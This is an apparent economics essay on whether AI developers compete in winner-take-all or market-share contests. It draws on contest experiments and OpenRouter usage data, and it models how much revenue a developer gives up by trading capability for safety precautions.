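Some rewards in AI plausibly come in steps. A phone maker that installs one assistant as the default gives that assistant's developer a large block of users and the runners-up none. A company that approves two AI suppliers creates two prizes and leaves a third developer with nothing. First place on a public leaderboard brings attention that fourth place doesn't, but customers can also see the scores and prices and may not care about a one-point gap.

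Market share can still change gradually with capability when each company buys only the model that does best on its own tests. If thousands of companies use different tests, a developer whose model becomes slightly less capable loses only a few of them as customers. Rank matters more when a few buyers control much of the revenue or when everyone relies on the same ranking.

Whether paying two suppliers instead of one reduces effort depends on how much luck affects who wins. Suppose three equal developers compete for a market of 100, and effort x costs x²/100. If a lottery allocates the contracts, with chances proportional to effort, each developer's effort is 33.3 when one supplier takes the whole market and 26.4 when two split it equally. If the best models always win, splitting the market raises average effort from 50 to 55.5, as in the example based on Fang and colleagues' result. The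 lottery seems closer to AI development, because training runs are uncertain and buyers test for different things.

Convex costs seem a reasonable assumption for developers that are short of compute. In the coming months a developer can't easily get more chips, so it has to take compute for capability research from other uses, starting with the least valuable. Over several years it can build data centres, and the cost of compute may rise much less steeply. Capability can still become more expensive, as in the earlier example, where each doubling of spending adds 7 points to a model's score and so every further 7 points cost twice as much as the previous 7. Entering the market is different, because a developer may have to invest heavily before it has a model worth selling, and more effort may become cheaper after that. Kim and colleagues note that when costs are neither convex nor concave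 throughout, the division of prizes that draws the most effort may be neither a single prize nor equal prizes for all but the last.

A tight limit on compute also weakens the effect of the prizes on effort. In the lottery example, splitting the market between two suppliers lowers effort by 37.5 percent if costs are linear, by 21 percent if they rise with the square of effort, and by 11 percent if they rise with its fourth power.

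## Why people overspend in contest experiments

People usually spend more in contests than the equilibrium amount, which is calculated for contestants who care only about money and make no mistakes. In the first laboratory test, in 1989, Millner and Pratt had pairs of participants compete for $8 in a lottery contest. Each would have spent $2 in equilibrium, but on average they spent significantly more.

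Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments of this kind. Participants overbid significantly in 28 of them, at rates from 10 to 256 percent, and the median rate over all 30 was 72 percent. At the median rate, two contestants competing for a prize of 100 would spend 43 each instead of the equilibrium 25, for a total of 86. Three would spend 38.2 each instead of 22.2, and their total of 115 would exceed the prize. A group of n contestants loses money once they overbid by more than 1/(n − 1), which is 33 percent for a group of four. In several of the experiments, participants lost money on average.

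The median is a poor guide to any particular contest because the overbidding rate depends on the design. Sheremeta estimates a rate of about 22 percent for a two-person contest where opponents change every round and each person's budget equals the prize. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2023) reanalysed the same data. Each additional contestant was associated with an overbidding rate about 20 percentage points higher, and people who played only once overbid by about 45 percentage points more than people who played repeatedly against changing opponents. Chowdhury and Marini warn that the pooled data fall short of the usual standards for combining studies. For example, averages from small and large experiments count equally, and all the experiments took place in five Western countries.

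### Three contests with the same prize

Cason and colleagues tested their model in 2020 with 144 students at Purdue University. In each round, a computer paired the students at random and gave each 100 francs of laboratory money to spend on an effort between 0 and 100. As in the model, effort e cost e²/100, and a random factor representing luck multiplied each student's effort.

The prize was always 100 francs. Every student played 20 rounds under each of the three payoff rules. The random factor lay between 0.5 and 1.5 in half of the sessions (low luck) and between 0 and 2 in the others (high luck).

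| Payoff rule | Luck | Equilibrium effort | Average effort | Equilibrium payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer takes all | Low | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Best performer takes all | High | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Lottery | Low | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Lottery | High | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
| Share contest | Low | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Share contest | High | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 |

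Effort was highest when the best performer took everything, as the equilibrium predicts. But this was the only rule under which students didn't overspend. They spent less than the equilibrium amount when luck played a small role and roughly matched it when luck played a large one.

Although the equilibrium is the same in both contests, students' effort was 48 percent above it in the lottery, compared with 31 percent (low luck) and 36 percent (high luck) in the share contest. The difference in money is larger because costs rise with the square of effort. With low luck, the average student spent 30.3 francs a round in the lottery and 22.9 in the share contest, compared with 12 in equilibrium.

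Payoffs were also more unequal in the lottery. Their standard deviation was about 50 francs, compared with 16.5 in the share contest with low luck and 27.2 with high luck.

Sharing the prize reduced effort, but by much less than the equilibrium implies. When luck plays a small role, replacing a rule that gives the best performer the whole prize with the share contest should cut effort by 51 percent, but students cut it by 28 percent. When luck plays a large role, the predicted cut is 38 percent and the actual cut was 17 percent. Part of the shortfall may come from how the experiment presented the choice. Cason and colleagues suggest that students may have leaned towards 50, the middle of the scale. This would pull high efforts down and low efforts up, making any two payoff rules look more alike.

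In several earlier experiments, people in share contests spent close to the equilibrium amount. Those experiments involved no luck, so a contestant could see exactly what each unit of effort earned. Cason and colleagues think this may explain why their result differed. If so, their result is more relevant to AI, because a developer doesn't know in advance how capable its next model will be.

### When contestants can stay out

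Unlike the subjects in that experiment, the 69 students in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) could decline to compete. The task was to add up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes. A student could earn 2 francs (40 cents) for each correct sum, or compete against three others for 100 francs ($20). The contest was winner-take-all in three rounds, and in three others the four contestants divided the prize in proportion to their correct sums. The three rivals' scores came from earlier sessions. Before choosing, the student saw how many sums each rival had solved when paid 2 francs per sum.

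| Rivals | Entered winner-take-all | Entered proportional |
|---|---|---|
| A group with a "superstar" | 7% | 51% |
| Stronger group, no superstar | 25% | 43% |
| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| All rounds | 41% | 62% |

Almost no students who faced a superstar (someone with one of the highest scores in the earlier sessions) entered a winner-take-all contest, but half still entered when the prize was proportional. Students who faced weak rivals entered nearly every contest of either kind.

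Contestants solved 1,509 sums in the proportional contests, 40 percent more than the 1,077 they solved in the winner-take-all contests. The extra sums came from additional entrants, because the payoff rule had no significant effect on how many sums a given student solved. The average entrant solved one sum fewer in the proportional contests because weaker students had joined.

Those who stayed out also kept adding numbers, for 2 francs a sum. With their work included, the totals are nearly the same, at 2,580 and 2,517. The proportional prize drew effort into the contest without creating much new effort. A market that rewards developers by market share might likewise keep a trailing AI company building frontier models when it would otherwise have turned to other products.

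Students also entered too often. In 36 percent of their entries, they could have expected to earn more from the 2-franc rate, while in only 8.5 percent of their decisions to stay out could they have expected to earn more by entering. For example, one student who had solved 14 sums faced rivals who had solved 13, 15 and 21. He could expect to earn about 22.5 francs on average from the proportional contest, compared with about 32.3 from the 2-franc rate.

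### Mistakes and misjudged odds

One explanation for overbidding is that people make mistakes. Somebody who doesn't understand a contest may pick an effort almost at random, and random choices average half of the budget. Sheremeta tested this by having groups of four compete for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium effort is 22.5. Participants with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. The budget shouldn't matter to someone who calculates correctly, because both budgets are larger than 22.5.

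Chowdhury and Marini's estimates suggest that overbidding rises with the budget until the budget reaches about 1.4 times the prize, and then falls. So people don't seem to simply spend more freely as they feel richer. Chowdhury and Marini accept an earlier explanation that a larger budget leaves more room for error, until people feel rich enough to care less about the prize.

Mistakes would also explain why overbidding rises with the number of contestants. Each contestant's equilibrium effort falls as rivals join, but people who choose at random out of confusion don't reduce their effort. Lim and colleagues, whose experiment Sheremeta reviews, found overbidding of 30 percent with two contestants, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. At 230 percent, the nine contestants together spend nearly three times the value of the prize.

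Wrong guesses about what rivals will do don't fully explain overspending. In a lottery with a prize of 100, the best reply is never more than 25, whatever the rivals spend, so spending 35 is a mistake under any belief about them. People also overspend in experiments where they see the rival's spending before choosing their own.

Such mistakes reduce a contestant's expected payoff only slightly, because the payoff curve is nearly flat around the optimum. If two people compete for 100 and one spends 30 instead of 25, that person's average payoff falls by less than half a unit. With four contestants, doubling spending from 18.75 to 37.5 lowers it by 3.75. A contestant who learns only whether they won or lost would need many rounds to notice a loss of that size.

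In *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014) tested the effect of a flat payoff function by varying whether a lottery awarded the prize or contestants shared it, and whether the cost of each further unit of effort was constant or rising. The equilibrium effort was the same in every version. Participants came closer to it when they shared the prize, and closer still when costs were also rising, which makes large errors more expensive.

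The sharing part of this experiment can't isolate flatness as the cause, because a share contest also gives clearer feedback and has no odds to misjudge and no single winner. The change in costs is a cleaner test because it makes overspending more expensive without changing how contestants win.

Misjudged odds are a limited explanation for overspending, because they can raise effort in large contests but lower it in small ones. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones. Baharad and Nitzan applied this finding to contests. With fifteen contestants and a prize of 100, the bias raises each contestant's equilibrium effort from about 6 to 7. With two, it lowers effort from 25 to 13, because people respond too weakly to changes in middling chances. With three, effort falls from 22.2 to 11.6. So if only a few developers were competing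 for a lottery-like prize, this bias would make them spend less.

People who dislike risk or losses also put less effort into these contests. In Cason and colleagues' 2020 experiment, students who were risk-averse in a separate task chose efforts about 3 to 6 points lower. Neither trait can explain overspending, but both help explain why some people spend much more than others.

### Paying to win nothing

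To test whether people value winning itself, Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120 over 30 rounds, then once more for a prize of zero. Participants knew they would have to pay whatever they bid, but more than 40 percent still bid when the prize was zero. Those who bid more in that round had also tended to bid more for the prize of 120 (the rank correlation was 0.31).

When Cason and colleagues repeated the test in 2020, almost 60 percent of their students paid to compete for a prize worth nothing. The 15 students who chose efforts of 60 or more also chose efforts about 9 points higher than the rest in each of the three contests for money.

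The measured effect is modest. In the lottery, students who put in 10 more points of effort for the worthless prize put in about 1.3 more for the real one. Effort for the worthless prize averaged roughly 18 points, so this relationship accounts for two or three of the 17 points by which students overspent in the low-luck lottery. That could be an underestimate, because one round is a noisy measure of how much someone likes to win. It could also be an overestimate, since some students may have put in effort for the worthless prize because the experimenter seemed to expect it, or because they were confused in both tasks.

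Sheremeta models the wish to win as an extra reward W on top of the money prize V. In a lottery with n contestants, the equilibrium effort becomes

$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}(V + W)$$

so people overbid by the fraction W/V. For the wish to win to produce the median overbidding rate of 72 percent on its own, winning would have to be worth 72 percent of the prize.

In a share contest nobody wins the prize as a whole, and this may be one reason why people overspend less there. But a company can still care about having the best model. Let $s_i$ be developer i's market share and $p_i$ its chance of being first. Its payoff, including the satisfaction of being first, is then

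$$V s_i + W p_i - x_i$$

The first term is the ordinary share contest, and the second adds a winner-take-all race for W. Take again the market worth 100 with capability scores of 50, 46 and 4. A 10 percent cut in capability reduces the leader's revenue by only 2.6 but drops it to second place. If W is 30, the leader also loses 30 in value that would not appear in its accounts.

The extra reward also raises spending when developers are equal. Suppose three developers compete in a market with r = 1, and the chance of being first follows the ratio formula with an exponent of 2, because quality affects who is first more sharply than it affects market share. Each developer's equilibrium effort rises from 22.2 to 35.6. Its revenue is still 33.3, so it loses 2.2 but continues because it values being first. A decisive prize paid in money would enter the formula in the same way.

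Contestants may also care about how much more they earn than their rivals. In a two-person contest with r = 1 and a prize of 100, equilibrium effort rises from 25 to 37.5 if each contestant values a one-dollar lead over the other as much as a dollar of their own earnings. A share contest does not weaken this motive, because a customer who switches companies raises one company's earnings and lowers the other's.

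The evidence for this motive is mixed. Mago and colleagues classified 67 percent of their participants as seeking a higher payoff than others in their group, and found that participants spent less when they could see photographs of their opponents. Cason and colleagues measured similar attitudes by letting students decide what a stranger would earn. About 15 percent cut the stranger's payment from $2 to $1 although they gained nothing by it. These students put in slightly less effort than average in the lottery and the share contest, whereas spite would suggest more effort. Overall, such attitudes had no reliable relationship with effort.

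### From students to AI companies

These experiments all studied individuals playing for small sums, many of them undergraduates. In the 2020 experiment, the prize in each round was worth $2.50, and students earned an average of $24.50 in about 90 minutes. None of the experiments involved companies, boards or investors, so any conclusion about AI developers is an analogy. The ranking of the payoff rules is likely to carry over better than the amount of overspending, which varied greatly with budgets, group size and practice. Cason and colleagues, citing a 2015 survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, say that experiments generally confirm the direction of the theory's predictions even when the predicted spending levels are wrong.

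How much the wish to win matters to an AI company depends on whether W grows with the stakes. If winning is worth an extra dollar or two regardless of the stakes, W has a large effect on a contest for $2.50 and almost none on a market worth billions. If W grows with the importance of the contest, it could matter a great deal, since building the most capable AI system would bring far more prestige than beating a stranger in a laboratory. Sheremeta leaves open whether W depends on the size of the prize, and bids for a prize of zero can't settle it.

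The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei in favour of a common pause don't settle how much either of them cares about being first. A person who badly wanted to win could sincerely favour a common pause. In the example with W at 30, if all three developers halve their effort, each has the same chance of being first as before and goes from losing 2.2 to earning 15.6.

A bid for a worthless prize is better evidence of a wish to be first because it costs money. The nearest equivalent for a company would be spending compute to lead a public ranking that its customers ignore. Even this would be hard to interpret, because a high ranking might help the company hire researchers or raise capital, which would make the spending an ordinary business investment. The same applies if talented staff prefer to work on the most capable model, since the company then has a financial reason to act on its employees'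 wish to be first.

Investors who care only about profit should push a company back towards the money-maximizing effort, but they would struggle to detect a small excess because payoffs change little near the optimum. A developer that spends 30 instead of 25 in a market worth 100 loses less than half of one percent of the market's value, which would be hard to notice among the other uncertainties of the business.

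Investors should notice a large excess. If the two rivals in the W example each spend 35.6, an investor in the third company would want it to spend 13.2 and earn 2.4 instead of matching them and losing 2.2. Investor discipline at one company could therefore cut its spending by almost two thirds. But investors won't press for this if they expect a decisive prize, or if they are overconfident themselves, like the students who entered too many contests.

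How a company gets its money may also affect how much it spends. Price and Sheremeta found that people spent less in a contest when they had earned their budget than when they had received it as a gift. People also spent less when they received the money in small portions than when they received it all at once. A founder spending investors' capital may resemble the participants with gift money, and funding in stages may work like small portions. These are guesses about companies, but researchers could test them by comparing how developers with different kinds of funding behave.

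Companies can also hire analysts and learn from experience, and experience reduces overbidding in the laboratory. But students can play 20 rounds of a contest in an hour, and each round resembles the last. A frontier developer makes far fewer decisions about major training runs, and its rivals and the technology have changed by the time it makes the next one. In that respect, it is more like the people who played only once, who overbid the most.

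## How closely AI revenue follows relative capability

The models and experiments discussed so far take the payoff rule as given. In the AI market, customers set the rule when they choose which AI models to pay for and how much to use them. Premise 1 of the case for market share, that revenue rises smoothly with relative capability, is therefore a claim about demand.

### How customers' choices produce a share contest

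Suppose each customer buys the model worth most to it. Model i is worth $\gamma q_i - \alpha p_i$ plus a personal term, where $q_i$ is the model's capability, $p_i$ its price and α customers' sensitivity to price. The personal term covers whatever makes a model suit one customer better than another, such as its writing style or its fit with software the customer already uses. If the personal terms vary independently and follow the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the fraction of customers who choose model i is

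$$s_i = \frac{e^{\gamma q_i - \alpha p_i}}{e^{\gamma q_1 - \alpha p_1} + \dots + e^{\gamma q_n - \alpha p_n}}$$

When firms charge equal prices, the prices cancel out and leave the logit contest formula. The market divides smoothly only because customers' tastes differ, and the sensitivity γ is large when customers judge models alike and small when they don't. A ten-point lead over a single equally priced rival wins 73 percent of customers when γ is 0.1 and practically all of them when γ is 1.

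A share contest can also arise when everyone sells the same thing. In Cournot competition, named after a nineteenth-century French economist, firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts until customers buy all of it. Suppose customers spend V in total whatever the price. The price is then V divided by total output, and a firm that produces $y_i$ earns

$$\frac{V\,y_i}{y_1 + y_2 + \dots + y_n}$$

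which is exactly the Tullock share with r at 1. With V at 100 and outputs of 50, 30 and 20, the price is 1 and the firms earn 50, 30 and 20. If the largest cuts its output to 45, the price rises to 1.053 and its revenue falls to 47.4, the same as when the leader in the three-developer market took a 10 percent precaution. For AI, output has to mean useful work done, so that a less capable model counts as less output.

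Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, showed that certain innovation contests and patent races share this structure too. Loury's patent race is an example. Let firm i finish at rate $h_i$, let H be the sum of all firms' rates, and let ρ be the rate at which firms discount later income. The prize is then worth, on average,

$$\frac{V h_i}{H + \rho} = \frac{VH}{H+\rho}\times\frac{h_i}{H}$$

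to firm i. The last factor is a Tullock share, and the factor before it is a prize that grows as the firms together work faster. If three firms each finish at a rate of 0.5 a year and ρ is 0.1, a prize of 100 is worth 93.8. If all of them halve their pace, it is worth 88.2.

The equivalence holds for contestants who choose their effort once and care only about their average payoff. It doesn't cover a laboratory that speeds up when it sees a rival pull ahead, or competition that continues after the first winner emerges. Two games with the same formula can also have different values of r, which can be estimated only from data on customers.

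### Shares of usage, revenue and profit

Most public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of competing models through one connection. It publishes how many tokens each model processes. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and AI companies bill by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined these records with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

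Share of tokens can differ greatly from share of revenue. Developers publish open models, so any company with enough computing power can run them. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Open models processed about 25 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. If their price were a tenth of the closed models' price, they would bring in about 3 percent of revenue.

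Profit can be split more unevenly than revenue. Suppose three developers earn revenue of 50, 30 and 20, and each has spent 22.2 on its model. Their profits are 27.8, 7.8 and −2.2, so the leader has half of the revenue but 83 percent of the combined profit. When a developer decides whether to take a precaution, though, the relevant loss is the forgone revenue minus the cost of serving the customers who would leave, because the money spent on its model is already gone.

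The market is also growing quickly. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures that companies' spending on direct access to models more than doubled in the first half of 2025, reaching $8.4 billion after starting the year at $3.5 billion. A developer whose share fell from 50 to 25 percent in that time would still have increased its sales by 20 percent.

Growth that would happen anyway doesn't change what a lead is worth as a proportion of revenue. Growth that a developer causes does. If, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, one more point of capability enlarges the whole market by a fraction β, it raises the developer's revenue by the fraction

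$$\beta + \gamma(1 - s)$$

With γ at 0.1 and β at 0.02, one more point of capability raises the revenue of a developer with a 50 percent share by 7 percent, 5 percent from rivals and 2 percent from new spending. A developer gains the 2 percent whatever its rank. If every developer gave up a point, shares would not change, but total spending would fall, and each developer would lose 2 percent of its revenue for every developer that slowed.

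### What happens when a new model appears

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked usage on OpenRouter around three model releases in early 2025. Usage of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks, although it could keep growing more slowly afterward.

New models differed in where their usage came from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while rival models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, overtook its competitors without any of them visibly losing usage. Demirer and colleagues found the same two patterns in later releases. One exception was Google's more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained share while usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek flattened.

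A company's market share can fall even if it loses no customers. If Anthropic processes 50 of every 100 tokens and a newcomer brings in 25 more from new users, Anthropic's share drops to 40 percent while its usage stays the same. Something like this happened in August 2025, when xAI released a programming model called Grok Code Fast 1. The model won a very large share within a week, but usage of Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps the leading programming model at the time, stayed on its earlier trend. xAI had subsidized the price and made deals with coding tools, one of which offered the model for free.

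These comparisons are weaker than they look because they are reliable only if nothing else relevant happened in the same weeks and the release didn't draw people to OpenRouter who had been buying elsewhere. If it did, some of the apparent market growth was business taken from rivals that OpenRouter's records don't cover.

In the Azure data, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a much sharper effect. When it arrived in May 2024, the share of customers using the two most popular older models dropped immediately. Most of Azure's widely used models came from OpenAI, so this drop too probably reflects customers upgrading from one of the company's models to another.

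### Capability leads and market position

Market shares would swing constantly if customers followed small differences in capability, because the lead changes often. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, but Epoch counts 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

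Many of these changes replaced one model with another from the same company. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4. Epoch also treats any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, and the uncertainty range around each score was more than ten points wide.

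A year of revenue spans about seven such leads, so annual figures can't show how much revenue any one lead brought in. The revenue figures that AI companies publicize don't isolate the effect of capability either. Many are run rates, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, and they mix consumer subscriptions with sales to businesses. Revenue can also rise because a company hired more salespeople or obtained enough chips to serve customers it had been turning away.

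Usage shares on OpenRouter are a closer match in time, but they didn't follow the index. OpenAI's models led the index for at least 217 of the 294 days between mid-December 2024 and early October 2025. Over most of that period, Google and Anthropic together processed more than half of OpenRouter's tokens. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent in early 2025, while OpenAI's o1 led the index.

The same mismatch appears in later data. A student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), found that Google, xAI and Anthropic processed the most tokens on OpenRouter between late August 2025 and February 2026. The table lists Epoch's scores for a flagship model from each of OpenRouter's five largest developers at the end of 2025, and the shares the logit formula would give them at equal prices.

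| Developer and model | Epoch index | Share if γ = 0.1 | Share if γ = 0.3 | Share if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 29.5% | 47.9% | 78.0% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 25.9% | 32.6% | 21.5% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | 17.7% | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 147.1 | 13.8% | 4.9% | under 0.1% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.6 | 13.1% | 4.2% | under 0.1% |

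OpenAI would come first at any positive γ, but it wasn't among the three largest in the token data. A plausible explanation is that xAI's customers wanted a cheap programming model and many of OpenAI's customers bought from it directly. Explaining the ranking by capability alone would require a negative γ, meaning that customers preferred weaker models, which is less plausible.

OpenRouter handles about 2 percent of the tokens processed worldwide, according to Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, and about 1 percent of spending, according to research by Nagle and Yue that MIT Sloan describes. Its users are disproportionately programmers and start-ups, and it leaves out consumer products such as ChatGPT. Its data therefore can't rule out a close link between capability and revenue in the rest of the market.

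### What is known about decisiveness

There appears to be no published estimate of r or γ for capability in the AI market. Gan assumes a sensitivity of 0.075 per month of lead rather than estimating it from customers' behaviour. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) also has a parameter called γ, but it describes how the price customers will pay rises with a model's quality, not how they respond to one company's lead over another.

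For price, there is something close to an estimate of r. Many companies host the same open model and charge different prices for it. Demirer and colleagues compared these hosts on the same days and found a price elasticity of −1.11, which means that a host charging 10 percent more processes about 10 percent fewer tokens. If one divided by the price replaces effort in the ratio formula, this corresponds to an r of about 1.1. So even when the product is identical, the cheapest seller doesn't get all the business. Part of the response to price comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts.

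Demirer and colleagues found that one more point on a benchmark index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis goes with a price about 3.9 percent higher. This gives a rough figure for capability under two strong assumptions. The first is that the premium is exactly what the extra point is worth to customers, and the second is that customers respond to price differences between models as they do to price differences between hosts. Then γ is about 1.11 × 0.039, or 0.04 per point, and a ten-point lead at equal prices would win 61 percent of a two-company market. But prices also reflect what a model costs to run, and customers may compare different models quite differently from copies of one model. The calculation therefore illustrates what an estimate would need, but isn't itself an estimate.

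Lisk's thesis comes closest to a full demand model. He grouped the models into 20 products and estimated how customers switch between them when prices change. He controlled for quality using public ratings from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers. His central result is that products compete mostly within their own group, open or closed. When one product's price rises by 10 percent, usage of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3 percent on average, and usage in the other group rises by less than 0.1 percent.

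This breaks the independence assumption behind both the ratio and the logit formulas, under which departing customers go to rivals in proportion to market share. A closed developer that falls behind would lose customers mainly to other closed developers, so the relevant contest for Anthropic or OpenAI may have fewer players than the whole market.

Lisk's estimates of price sensitivity are less certain because he had to assume how much usage takes place outside OpenRouter. Changing that assumption moved the average elasticity from −0.78 to −1.10 but hardly affected the contrast between the groups.

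Estimating γ for capability requires separating the effect of capability from the effects of price, distribution and habit. Price is the hardest to separate because the prices of closed models rarely change. Lisk found that only about 0.02 percent of the price variation in his data came from individual models changing price over time, so a new capability level usually comes with a new price. Distribution matters because a coding tool's default model gains users who never compared it with others. Revenue can also affect capability, since a company with more revenue can buy more compute and train a better model.

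Customers' habits make short leads look less valuable than lasting ones. Suppose a lead would eventually raise a developer's share from 50 to 60 percent, but only 20 percent of customers reconsider their choice each month. After seven weeks, the median length of a lead on Epoch's index, the developer's share would be only 53 percent. A study of those seven weeks would find a small effect, even though a developer that stayed ahead for two years would gain almost the full ten points.

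It is unclear how strong habit is. Borri and colleagues report that 70 percent of OpenRouter accounts used models from at least two companies, which suggests that switching is easy. But on Azure, more than half of the firms used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several gave more than 90 percent of their usage to one. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that firms were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work between models.

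Demirer and colleagues note that the ideal experiment would give a random subset of users access to a new model. AI companies could run something like this during staged releases, and cloud services that sell several companies' models could do it for rival products.

### The case that winners take most

The opposite view also starts from the Azure figures. If most firms give nearly all their usage to one model, the market looks smooth only because different firms choose different models, and it would stop looking smooth if buyers came to want the same thing.

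Within particular uses, AI revenue may already go disproportionately to the most capable models. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Demirer and colleagues found values between 3,000 and 5,000 for many uses, including programming and health, which is about what two or three equal firms would produce. Translation came close to 8,000. In programming, the top position passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 and then to 4 immediately after each release, and programmers widely preferred Anthropic's models until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived. Open models may also earn only about 3 percent of revenue despite similar benchmark scores, which would suggest that models slightly behind the leaders earn disproportionately little.

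Concentration alone doesn't establish that capability decides the winner. Translation is the most concentrated use that Demirer and colleagues studied, yet its customers use the least capable models, at some of the lowest prices. Across all uses, 90 percent of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less on the Artificial Analysis index (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) when the best model scored above 0.7. One company can dominate a market even when r is close to zero, if customers stay with it out of habit or because it is cheap.

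Concentration has also been falling across the market as a whole. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a preprint that uses OpenRouter data among other sources, reports that the market's concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal competitors to five.

Turnover in market share is better evidence of decisiveness than concentration is, and it is the strongest support for the winner-take-most view. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most used models in December had existed in February. But the company that led Epoch's capability index for most of the year was not one of the three, and the largest single shift in share went to a model that was free to use. A developer selling to programmers probably does face a steep contest, but price, speed and a place in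 the right coding tool can outweigh a few points of capability.

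## What a safety precaution costs under each payoff rule

Premise 2 of the case for market share is that, under smooth payoffs, a small loss of capability reduces revenue only slightly. The rule for effort also holds when x is capability, so a developer with market share s that gives up 1 percent of its capability loses about r(1 − s) percent of its revenue.

If a precaution lowers capability by 1 percent, a developer with a third of the market loses 0.67 percent of its share when r is 1 and 2.0 percent when r is 3. A developer with 60 percent of the market loses only 0.4 percent when r is 1. Larger developers lose proportionally less because they make up more of the industry total, so the total falls more when their capability does. Under the logit formula in Fudenberg and Koh's example, giving up one point of capability lowers a developer's share s by the fraction γ(1 − s).

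The table gives the fraction of revenue that a developer loses under each payoff rule by giving up 5 percent of its capability. The developer scores 50 on the capability index and has one rival. The tournament pays 60 to the better developer and 40 to the other.

| Payoff rule | Rival scores 48 | Rival scores 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all race | 100% | 0% |
| Tournament, 60 and 40 | 33% | 0% |
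| Share contest, r = 1 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Share contest, r = 3 | 7.2% | 1.0% |

As in the earlier three-developer market, close rivals lose less by being cautious under smooth payoffs than under winner-take-all, while a clear leader loses more. In a winner-take-all race against the rival on 48, the leader can give up just under 4 percent of its capability and keep its whole payoff, but it loses all of it if it gives up slightly more.

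Raising the decisiveness r from 1 to 3 also has opposite effects in the two columns. It almost triples the market share lost to a precaution when the rivals are nearly level, but reduces that loss when the leader is far ahead, because the higher r gives the leader 94 percent of the market instead of 71.

Under proportional payoffs, a precaution costs the trailing developer the largest share of its revenue. With scores of 50 and 20 and r at 3, giving up 1 percent of capability costs the leader 0.2 percent of its revenue and the laggard 2.8 percent. In a race that the best developer always wins, the laggard has no revenue to lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. Lagging participants chose unsafe development more often, but the risk fell on the participant who took it,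 so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when an accident would hurt their rivals or strangers.

### Who bears the loss from an accident

Whether a developer pays this price depends on what an accident would cost it. Suppose three equal developers have already paid for their compute and now choose only how much capability to give up for safety. A developer that takes no precautions has a 30 percent chance of an accident. Each percent of capability it gives up removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. If z is (roughly) the proportion of capability given up, the chance of an accident is

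$$P = 0.3\,e^{-kz}, \qquad k = 10$$

These numbers are invented, and 30 percent is high so that the effects are easy to see.

Start with an accident that destroys only the revenue of the developer that caused it, whose customers then stop buying AI altogether. The developer's expected revenue is Vs(1 − P). It keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost as much revenue as it saves, which happens when

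$$r(1-s) = \frac{kP}{1-P}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{r(1-s)}{k + r(1-s)}$$

When r is 1, each developer gives up 14.5 percent of its capability and accepts a 6.3 percent chance of an accident. When r is 3, it gives up 5.7 percent and accepts a 16.7 percent chance of an accident. Above an r of about 6.4, no developer takes any precautions, even though each developer's revenue is at stake.

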